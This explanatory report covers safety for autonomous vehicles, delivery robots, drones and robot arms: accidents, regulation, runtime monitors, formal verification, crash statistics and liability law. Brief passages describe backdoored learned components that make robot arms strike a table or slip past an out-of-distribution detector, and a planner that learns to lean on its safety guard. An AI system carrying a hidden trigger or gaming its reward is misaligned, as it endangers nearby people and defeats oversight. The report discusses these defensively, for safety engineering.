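Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, in December 2024. Records from the NTSB show that the drones' lidar gave false height readings in light rain. Their software then registered them as landed and cut power to the propellers while they were still about 60 metres up. A recent software update had reportedly made the sensor more prone to such errors. The MK30 also lacked the switches that Amazon's previous model had on its underside to detect contact with the ground.

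An MK30 weighs about 38 kilograms with a parcel. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 60 metres gives it

38 × 9.8 × 60 ≈ 22,000 joules

which is more than 300 times the energy of the pavement robot, although the two weigh about the same. Nobody was hurt at the test site. Over a street, everything below the drone would have been at risk.

According to the public account, the causes were the height readings and the software's response to them. The account does not identify a learned component, and a program with hand-written rules could easily make this error. Cutting the motors is the correct action after a landing, so an engineer who tested that command on the ground would have found nothing wrong with it.

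The accident matters for neural networks because a drone's backup system has to detect that the main system is wrong and then keep the drone balanced, estimate its height and find somewhere to land. If the backup gets its height from the same faulty sensor as the main system, its estimate may be wrong in the same way. When the perception network in a slow pavement robot becomes unreliable, a simple program can often stop the robot with little information about the scene.

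### Robot arms and people within reach

An industrial arm usually stays in one place, so its maker can put a fence around it. There is no fence when people share the arm's workspace, and a fence doesn't protect someone who goes inside it to repair the arm.

In November 2023, a robot arm at a vegetable distribution centre in South Korea killed a man who was inspecting its sensor. The arm, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. Press reports said it had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box, but they did not establish that the arm used a learned component to tell people from boxes. A simple sensor that detects any object in the pick-up area, without identifying it, could have triggered the same movement.

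Kinetic energy is a poor measure of this danger because an arm's motors keep supplying energy after contact, so even a slow arm can crush someone. A motor that pushes with a force of 1,000 newtons over 10 centimetres does 100 joules of work, more than the kinetic energy of the pavement robot, and it can keep pushing. Stopping the motors may not free the person, since many arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that work alongside people, therefore treats clamping separately from a brief knock.

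A learned policy makes it harder to predict where a robot arm will go. In LIBERO-PRO, learned components made simulated arms reach for a bottle that was no longer there. Learned components with a planted backdoor made real arms strike a table. A worker who reached into either spot would be in danger, even if the arm normally worked well.

People near a robot arm also have less time to react than people near a car. A gripper moving at one metre per second reaches a hand 30 centimetres away in 0.3 seconds, probably before a supervisor could press an emergency button.

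### Rules for pavement robots

Estonia's parliament passed a change to its traffic law for delivery robots on 14 June 2017, just over three months after its economic committee introduced the bill on 8 March, according to NJORD Law Firm. The firm's article from that time described a control centre where each robot had a person who could see how it was moving. Aaviksoo told ERR in 2026 that constant monitoring is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand robots. A lawmaker in 2017 could reasonably have expected much closer supervision than the robots now have.

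The law treats remotely driven vehicles differently from delivery robots that drive themselves. When a remotely driven taxi collided with a car in Tallinn in July 2026, its operator was about 15 kilometres away but was legally the driver and fully responsible for the taxi, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. A delivery robot that crosses a street by itself has no such driver when it sets off, although its operator still has duties after a crash.

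In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2020 that classifies delivery robots as pedestrians, and several other states give them a pedestrian's rights and duties. This lets a robot use pavements and crossings without the registration and equipment that a car needs. But Pennsylvania allows robots weighing up to 550 pounds (about 250 kilograms) without cargo to travel at up to 12 miles per hour on pavements and 25 miles per hour on roads. An empty robot of the maximum weight has about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy at the pavement speed limit, some 50 times as much as a full Starship robot, and nearly 16,000 joules at the road limit.

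Cities can add stricter conditions through permits where state law allows it. In December 2017, San Francisco limited testing to three robots per company and nine citywide. The robots could travel at no more than 3 miles per hour, with a person within 30 feet. Chicago allows pavement robots under a pilot programme. After a collision, a city that issues permits can reduce the number of robots or close an area to them without first establishing whether a neural network was at fault.

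Permits can also require companies to report collisions. This matters because NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers automated motor vehicles, so it probably doesn't apply to a robot that state law treats as a pedestrian. Estonia requires operators to report injuries that they can recognise, but its official register may still be incomplete. After the Tallinn collision, Pashkevich said that the register contained no accidents in which a delivery robot had caused casualties, but that some incidents might never have been reported to the police.

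Without reliable reporting, outsiders depend on videos, lawsuits and what companies choose to release. The bus in Tallinn had its own camera, but after a Starship robot hit a car waiting at traffic lights in Frisco, Texas, in 2020, the company reportedly refused to release its footage, according to the AI Incident Database.

Starship had 2,700 robots and planned to have 12,000 by 2027, according to Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. If each robot crossed as many roads as before and failed at the same rate, the larger fleet would have more than four times as many collisions. To tell whether the failure rate was falling, a regulator would need reports of crossings on red that ended without a collision, and the total number of crossings the robots made.

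## Safeguards that work without understanding the network

A delivery robot that misreads a traffic light can still avoid a collision if a separate program detects an approaching bus and holds the robot at the kerb. Such a program is a *runtime monitor*, which watches a component during operation and can overrule or stop it. The monitor only has to calculate whether an action leaves the robot a safe way out, which is often much simpler than working out why the network chose that action.

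### A simple controller in reserve

The usual arrangement is the *simplex architecture*, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the machine, and nobody has to prove anything about it. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A safety monitor watches the state of the machine and hands control to the safe controller when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller doesn't have to match the network's abilities. For example, it can stop a car without being able to drive it across a city.

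The monitor has to switch before the danger is too great for the safe controller to handle. It therefore asks whether the safe controller could still prevent a collision after one more step of the network's driving, whatever the network does in that step. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the network may keep control as long as

D > vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / (2b)

where *D* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *T* the time until the monitor can next act, *a* the car's strongest acceleration and *b* the braking that the safe controller can count on. The first two terms are the distance covered during the step, and the last is the stopping distance after it.

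The car in the first section's example travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the right-hand side comes to about 11.4 metres. The pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead, so the network has about 0.66 seconds to start braking. If it doesn't, the safe controller takes over and stops the car just before it reaches the pedestrian.

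That result depends on the value of *b*. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the same monitor would switch too late, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. If engineers assumed wet-road braking everywhere, the monitor would take over nearly 22 metres from any obstacle, even on a dry road. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the network can operate only where engineers have certified that the safe controller can recover, so an overcautious estimate of that region leaves much of the network's ability unused. They propose several safe controllers, with a region calculated for the current conditions.

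The condition for switching to the safe controller depends on the machine. For a motorised pendulum that has to stay upright, Nesti and colleagues calculated the angles and speeds from which the safe controller could still recover. For a small rover, they used a safety envelope, which sets limits on things such as speed and distance from obstacles. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys versions for driving, which check whether a planned manoeuvre would cause a collision, enter space that other road users could reach, or cross a road boundary, and whether a fallback would still be possible.

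Returning control to the network also requires care. If the monitor returned control at 11.5 metres, the network might drive straight back to the limit, and the car would jerk as control switched back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a larger margin for returning control than for taking it.

### When stopping is a poor fallback

Stopping can strand a delivery robot on a crossing, and a drone can't stop in the air. Even where stopping is safe, a safeguard that only stops the machine may make it useless.

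In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this in the CARLA simulator with an end-to-end driving network called TransFuser++. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with a stationary obstacle in the way. The unguarded car hit the obstacle in all ten runs, but only because the network couldn't react during the replay, so the crashes don't show how often it misses obstacles. Two guarded versions never hit the obstacle, but they also never finished the route, because the guard stopped the car and the researchers ended the run there.

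In another test, the obstacle stood close by in the neighbouring lane, where it was no threat.

| System | Collisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Guard that can only brake to a stop | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Guard that also uses the network's lane detection | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The guard with lane information could often just ease off the throttle. In a separate simulation with a different planner, the guard sent the planner the missed obstacle's location so that it could choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

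Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%, so the claim of safety depends on Bansal and colleagues' mathematical proof. The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it would not cover a pedestrian stepping out from between parked vans.

### A following distance with a proof

Moving traffic needs a rule that takes account of what other drivers may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules, known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, at the driving-technology company Mobileye. For one car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

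d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2c))

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time, the delay before it starts to brake.
- *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- *b* is the least braking it must apply afterwards.
- *c* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres before braking and 16² / 8 = 32 metres while braking, or 39.75 metres in all. The front car stops in 15² / 16 ≈ 14.1 metres. The rear car must therefore stay at least 25.7 metres behind.

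The proof only has to check the gap at the start and end of the manoeuvre. The front car brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both cars have stopped. If a gap remains then, the cars never touched. Whenever the gap falls to the minimum, the rear car has to respond as the formula assumes, which keeps the cars safe from one moment to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the lengthwise rules in a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step.

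Drivers still have to agree on the values. The guarantee fails if the front car can brake harder than *c*. Setting *c* to infinity would remove that risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 39.75 metres behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose values that balance safety against traffic flow.

RSS also aims only to keep the car from causing accidents, not to prevent every accident. It lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't step out in front of it. If one does, the car must respond as soon as it can see them, but it may already be too close to stop.

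### What happens when the front car vanishes from the list

The formula uses the distance to the front car and that car's speed *u*, both of which come from perception. Suppose the perception network misses the front car in the example. The list of objects is then empty, so the rule places no limit on the rear car, which carries on at 15 metres per second. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car hits it 2.65 seconds later without having slowed down, even though the software has followed RSS correctly.

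Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish a "safety-critic miss", where the system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, from a "safety-critic ghost", where it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one. A ghost can also cause a crash. The guard might brake at 8 metres per second squared for an object that isn't there. A human driver following at the same speed, who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs a gap of 19.7 metres to avoid hitting the car, so a gap of 15 metres would lead to a collision.

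### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An *out-of-distribution* detector, which flags inputs unlike the training data, could warn the guard that perception may be unreliable. It compares the current input, or the network's internal values, with those recorded during training, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The braking network in the first section shows how this works on a small scale. Its tester tried an empty road, a pedestrian in flat light, and a pedestrian with a shadow. If the training data contained only these scenes, the network's two units took only the values (0, 0), (1, 1) or (2, 0) in training. The untested scene, a shadow on an empty road, gives (1, 0), a distance of 1 from each of those. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm before the robot braked for the shadow.

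The same detector also gives false alarms and misses failures. After an engineer raises the braking threshold to 0.75, the robot handles the shadow correctly, but the detector still flags it. In the version with a backdoor, a pedestrian in flat light gives the familiar values (1, 1) even when the attacker's mark is in view. The robot drives on, and the detector raises no alarm because the mark bypasses the two units it monitors.

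Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more failures, but this also produces more false alarms. If a car checks its inputs ten times a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm (invented figures), it will get a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Passengers might tolerate that if each alarm only slowed the car a little, but they would be unlikely to accept an emergency stop each time.

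The detectors in the section on tampering produced both false positives and false negatives on simulated robot arms. Tesla's FSD failed to detect poor visibility or warned too late in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Nesti and colleagues suggest that this kind of detection could trigger their safety monitor, but leave it for future work.

### What a proof about a network covers

*Formal verification* examines the network itself. An engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet, and a program either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range or looks for a counterexample.

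For the braking network, the condition might be that the robot never brakes when no pedestrian is present, for any shadow strength *s* between 0 and 1. With p = 0, h1 equals *s*, h2 equals zero and the brake score is 0.5·s. The score can reach 0.5, above the original threshold of 0.4, so a verifier would find the fault even if nobody had thought to test a shadow alone. With the threshold at 0.75, it would prove the condition for all of the infinitely many shadow strengths.

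This was easy because it was clear which units were on and which were off. Each unit has two states, so a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ combinations, and within each combination the network is a linear formula. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 units, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their program avoided most of the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when necessary. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

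Those 45 networks were an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They took in a few measurements, such as the speed and course of both the aircraft and an intruder, and output advice on whether to turn. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never do when it is close and on a collision course. An engineer can write both conditions as ranges of distance, angle and speed.

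Verifiers have improved since then, but they are still far from proving much about a driving network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the problems on which research teams test their verifiers. The aircraft networks, with 13,000 parameters each, are still among them. Two other networks on the list are vision transformers, a type common in modern image systems, which their designers shrank to no more than 76,000 parameters to make them easier to verify. They classify small pictures with about 60% accuracy. The version of Alpamayo that NVIDIA plans to put in cars has around 2 billion parameters, some 26,000 times as many.

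Proofs are limited by what they cover as well as by the size of the network. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the conditions for it concern only small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. Proving that such a change doesn't alter the label gives little assurance about how the network will label a different picture of the same thing. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks scored 96% on German signs but only 82% on Chinese ones, and proofs about small changes to a few German pictures wouldn't reveal that weakness.

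### Why "never hit a pedestrian" is hard to write in pixels

To prove that a car never hits a pedestrian, an engineer would first have to specify which camera images contain one. No formula can do this, because people differ in size, clothing and posture, and may be half hidden or in the dark. A program that could do it perfectly would already solve the car's problem of detecting pedestrians.

Small pixel changes are a poor substitute. In the competition's vision-transformer problem, each colour value may change by at most one step out of 255. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel left in front of a white wall, the values along the edge of the coat can change by 200 steps, so the proof doesn't cover that movement.

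"Hit" is also difficult, because a collision depends on a sequence of actions. The verifier would have to follow the car and the pedestrian over several seconds, with each braking command changing the next image, and it would need assumptions about how the pedestrian moves.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using a second network to generate the images. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The generator produces the camera view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so the verifier can check whole ranges of position and heading. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include puddles or low sun.

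For now, engineers can prove much more about a small guard than about the large network it supervises, as the RSS proof shows.

### When the guard and the planner make the same mistake

If the guard gets its information from the network, such a proof is weak evidence that the whole car is safe. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, describes a controller that corrects a driving network's proposed path so that the car avoids obstacles. The controller gets its obstacle map from the same network, so it can help when the network detects a parked van and plans a bad path around it, but not when the network fails to detect the van.

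Bansal and colleagues gave their guard its own obstacle detector, which uses the geometry of lidar readings and no neural network. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + b

where *k* and *b* now depend on the sensor and the detection method. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres (invented values), it would detect a half-metre obstacle from up to 40 metres away, so the guarantee would apply only at speeds from which the car can stop within 40 metres.

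They also proved that the guard must not use any output on which the network's own obstacle detection depends, because one error there could make both miss an obstacle. They do allow it to use lane detection, since neither task depends on the other's result. However, an end-to-end network may calculate both results from the same early layers. An error in those layers could hide an obstacle from the planner and also make the guard assign it to the wrong lane, so the guard might ease off the throttle when it should brake. The paper's guarantee does not cover such double failures.

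Separate sensors help, but only if they fail for different reasons. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independently engineered sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each misses a danger with probability *p* per hour, the probability that the majority misses it is at most

3kp²

where *k* measures how strongly the errors are linked and is 1 if they are independent. (The paper calls this number *c*.) With p = 1 in 100,000 and k = 1, the result is 3 in 10 billion. The paper concludes that developers could test each system on about 100,000 hours of driving instead of testing the whole on a billion.

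Suppose that one hour in a million brings conditions that blind all three systems. The probability of a majority miss is then at least one in a million, over 3,000 times the earlier figure. A test of 100,000 hours would have only about a 10% chance of including such an hour, so developers would probably never discover the problem. The saving in test time depends on the assumption that the systems fail independently, which a test of that length can't check. The paper defends this assumption on physical grounds, for example that bad weather affects cameras but not radar. That is reasonable for those two sensors, but it doesn't rule out a fault in a shared power supply, clock or map.

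### When a working guard hides a bad planner

A guard that prevents collisions also removes the most obvious evidence that the planner is faulty. Motional's test car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, even though its planner ignored cyclists.

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and the guard catches 99 out of 100 (invented figures), leaving one collision every 100,000 miles. If a software update doubles the planner's error rate, the expected number of collisions in the next 10,000 miles rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, and the maker will probably see none either way. But the guard's interventions will rise from about 10 to about 20. By counting them, the maker can spot the deterioration within days instead of the years it might take from collisions alone.

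A count of interventions doesn't show which ones were necessary. For each one, engineers need the planner's proposed path, the guard's measurements, the condition that triggered the guard and the sensor recordings. They can then rerun the scene in simulation with the guard switched off to see whether the car would have crashed. Without this step, they might mistake a false detection for a planner error and train the network to brake when nothing is in the way.

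The guard can also affect what the network learns. If a planner is trained by trial and reward with the guard switched on, one that drives at obstacles and relies on the guard to brake may score as well as one that brakes in time. Developers can avoid this by deducting points each time the guard intervenes.

### What makers have disclosed

Several makers say they have such a layer, but their public descriptions leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. Waymo's onboard check of proposed paths may itself be partly a neural network, which would make it as hard to verify as the planner.

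NVIDIA plans to pair a classical system with a reasoning model. This would give the car an alternative if one of them produced a bad plan, but it would help much less if both relied on the same perception output. It is still unclear how Wayve's safety sub-system works, and Tesla's account of its end-to-end network doesn't make clear whether a separate check can overrule it.

Intervention rates would be especially useful, but makers could easily misuse them. A low rate may mean that the planner makes few errors or that the guard misses most of them. A maker would have to publish the rate alongside the number of collisions and the share of interventions that were necessary.

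## Approval and liability without an explanation

Regulators have to decide whether a driverless car may use the roads, and courts have to decide who pays when it injures someone. They can't wait until researchers learn to interpret large neural networks, so they use other evidence, such as crash counts, test results, recordings and the maker's own argument that the car is safe. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether this evidence is enough.

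### The case for judging by results

One side argues that safety rules exist to prevent injuries, and that a measured injury rate, unlike an explanation, shows fairly directly how well a system does that. Suppose an opaque driving system injures two people per million miles and a readable one injures three (invented figures). A regulator who insists on the readable system accepts 100 extra injuries per 100 million miles.

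The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that good evidence that a treatment works can justify using it before anyone can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding a complete explanation from a machine applies a double standard, because people can't fully explain their own decisions either and often reconstruct their reasons afterward.

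The comparisons of robots with aspirin and with human drivers are weaker than they first look. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, but a manufacturer can replace a car's network overnight. A driving examiner can watch a learner for less than an hour and then let them drive for decades because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in sunshine will also stop for one in an unusual coat, and won't brake for a shadow as if it were a pedestrian. The examiner has no such background knowledge about a network. A fault in a network is also present in every car that runs it, while a bad driver affects only the car they are driving.

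People who defend relying on the record can answer that these are reasons to test a network for longer than we test a person, not to demand an explanation. That is a good reply if the tests can trigger the failures that matter.

### The case for models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start, instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her reasons are that mistakes in some decisions are too harmful to accept, that explanations added afterwards can be wrong, and that developers can often build an interpretable model that performs as well as a black box.

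The experiments on heat maps and written reasoning traces support the second premise, but the third is in doubt for driving. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision, and none involves steering through traffic. If Waymo's Dolgov is right that nobody can write down all the variables good driving requires, a fully readable planner would drive worse.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, puts the burden of proof on those who defend black boxes. It argues that nobody has shown a black box to be necessary for any high-stakes decision, and that most developers never try to build an interpretable model instead. CW-Net gives this some support, since it barely reduced the driving quality of Motional's planner, but it made only one step of that planner readable.

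Rudin and Carlson also count a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret. Their example is a company's proprietary model that Google used instead of the US government's air quality index during the 2018 California wildfires. Disclosure alone might have let outsiders check that model, but it would not be enough for a large driving network.

Whether or not readable models are available, a crash rate is weak evidence about rare or new situations and about behaviour that an attacker has planted. A regulator who looked only at the crash record would miss faults that had not yet caused a crash. Engineers cannot yet rely on explanations to find such faults, because they have mostly used them to confirm faults they already suspected, so a regulator who required an explanation before approving anything would have no dependable one to ask for.

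### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo has the best data for testing the first position. EVWire, a trade newsletter, reports that the company's March 2026 update covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver. The update compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

The counts in the middle columns below follow from the published differences and percentages. The last column is a rough 95% range that includes chance variation in Waymo's count but no uncertainty in the human figure.

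| Outcome | Published reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Rough range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% (45 fewer) | about 48 | about 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% (306 fewer) | about 373 | about 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 82% (707 fewer) | about 862 | about 155 | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. They also do not depend on who caused the crash, because Waymo counts every crash its cars were involved in. At 170 million miles, the company reported reductions of 92%, 83% and 82%. That total includes the earlier miles, so some consistency with the earlier figures is expected.

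Human crash rates are harder to measure than Waymo's own. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles by Waymo's research team, bases the human rates on police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven. People don't call the police after every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate how many go unreported. This matters more for minor injuries than for serious ones.

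Outsiders can check part of Waymo's results. Waymo (2025) provides downloads so that researchers can reproduce them, and keeps earlier versions with notes on what changed. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, that reached the conclusion in the title. However, the institute relied on Waymo for an important part of the data, the mileage, which the company supplied voluntarily.

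The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Suppose sober, attentive drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average (an invented figure). Waymo's reduction would then fall from 82% to 64%, which is still large. A regulator who wanted Waymo to match a careful driver would need to know the reduction relative to careful drivers, which nobody can calculate from the published table.

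Deaths are so rare that even this record is too short to show whether self-driving vehicles cause fewer of them than human drivers do. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have about a 9% chance of driving that distance without a death. The table also omits dangerous behaviour that did not end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

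Within those limits, the record is strong evidence that Waymo's service has prevented many injuries where it operated. Nobody needed to interpret the network to establish this, so the first position passes its test for common kinds of harm.

### Why the record does not transfer

Another company cannot claim this result just because it uses a similar network, since its training data, sensors, guards and streets all differ. Usually nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for that company either, because American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, according to IIHS. Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but might be a very good one over 50 million.

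Waymo's fleet drives four million miles a week, so it collects evidence about a new version of its software quickly. On these figures, human drivers would have about 0.22 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a new version would need to drive nearly 14 million miles without such a crash, or about three and a half weeks, to show that it was no worse than human drivers. To show that it was no worse than its predecessor, it would need about 220 million miles without one, or a little over a year. A maker that sends out updates more often than that needs evidence other than the crash record to show that each one is as safe as the last.

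We can learn almost nothing about pavement robots from the comparison. Their speed and weight are quite different, and they can cause harm indirectly, as in Tallinn. It isn't even clear which humans to compare them with. A robot might replace a courier on a bicycle, a van driver, or a customer who would have walked to the shop, and nobody keeps good figures on how often any of these knock someone over on a pavement. Starship has published the distance its robots have travelled, 24 million kilometres, but a comparison would also need a count of injuries, and there is no equally complete public one.

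### What the safety standards require

The three main standards available to engineers are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None makes approval depend on explaining why a network produced a particular action.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means protection against danger from a system that is working as designed. In the Tallinn collision, a broken light sensor would be an ordinary fault under a different standard, but ISO 21448 would apply if the sensor worked and the software picked the wrong traffic signal. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then reduce the known hazards and test widely enough to argue that few unknown ones remain. The unknown hazards are the r₀ term in the risk formula in the section on testing.

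ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including how developers choose training data, train and test a network, and monitor it after release. Developers must argue, with evidence, that the component meets its safety requirements. They may use an explanation method as part of that evidence, but the specification doesn't require a full explanation.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the *safety case*, a written argument that supports each safety claim with reasoning and each piece of reasoning with evidence. For example, a maker might claim that its car will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane. The reasoning could be that a separate guard brakes whenever the planner fails to, and the evidence could be a mathematical proof, brake measurements and lidar tests.

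A maker can complete this safety case without knowing how the planner works. An assessor who doubts the case can challenge specific points, such as whether the guard and the planner share a sensor or whether the brakes were tested in the wet. But the maker writes the argument, and the assessor may overlook a hazard that the maker missed.

### The United Nations rules in late 2026

The same idea is now central to international vehicle rules. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for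 a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by the end of January 2027.

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account written shortly before the vote, makers will have to run a safety management system, an organised process for finding and controlling hazards. They will also have to submit a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests, to an authority or assessor. After release, they must monitor their vehicles and report significant safety events. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, so Tesla's supervised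 FSD would fall outside them.

The required level of safety is that of a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, but also vaguer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, with no method presumed better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to meet the standard while defining a competent and careful driver differently.

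Few of the requirements are tests with a fixed pass mark. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This suits systems that face a huge variety of traffic situations, since a maker could train a network to pass any fixed set of tests. But it depends heavily on the assessor's skill. Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from September 2026.

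The published outlines don't require a maker to explain how its network reaches a decision. Japan raised the subject in October 2026. Its paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists three concerns about end-to-end systems: people can see little of how such a system decides, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the drafting group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

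Regulators have also not settled how to handle retraining. In 2024 the UN forum recommended that AI updates should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators instead check how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that they would not have to approve every model update again. This would be much quicker, but regulators would have to trust the company's process to catch a regression like the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

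The European Commission tested whether simple measurements could warn of crashes before they happen, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. A regulator could use such measurements to notice within weeks that a new version of a driving system follows too closely. They would not help with a car that keeps a safe distance but fails to recognise a school bus.

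### American crash reports

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the UN template, but NHTSA has not committed to adopting it. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments on the guidance until at least July 2027.

Under a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021, companies must report specified crashes in which an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use at the time or shortly before. The reports record what happened but contain no safety case or explanation of the software. NHTSA uses them mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It can then ask a company for much more information, as it did when it requested planned paths and video from Waymo.

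| | Explanation of the network's decisions | Test evidence | Records from the road | Reasoned safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Not required | Yes | Yes, after release | Yes, an argument for release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional as evidence | Yes | Yes, after release | Yes, for the AI component |
| UL 4600 | Not required | Yes, to support claims | Yes | Yes |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | No duty in the published outlines | Simulation, track and road | Monitoring and event reports | Yes |
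| US crash-reporting order | Not required | No | Crashes, but not mileage | No |

### How the new European liability law handles complexity

These rules help a regulator more than an injured person, who has to prove a case about one event. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with that problem. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

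Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out. An injured pedestrian can usually prove the damage with medical records. The defect is much harder to prove, because the manufacturer holds the logs and even its engineers may be unable to interpret the network.

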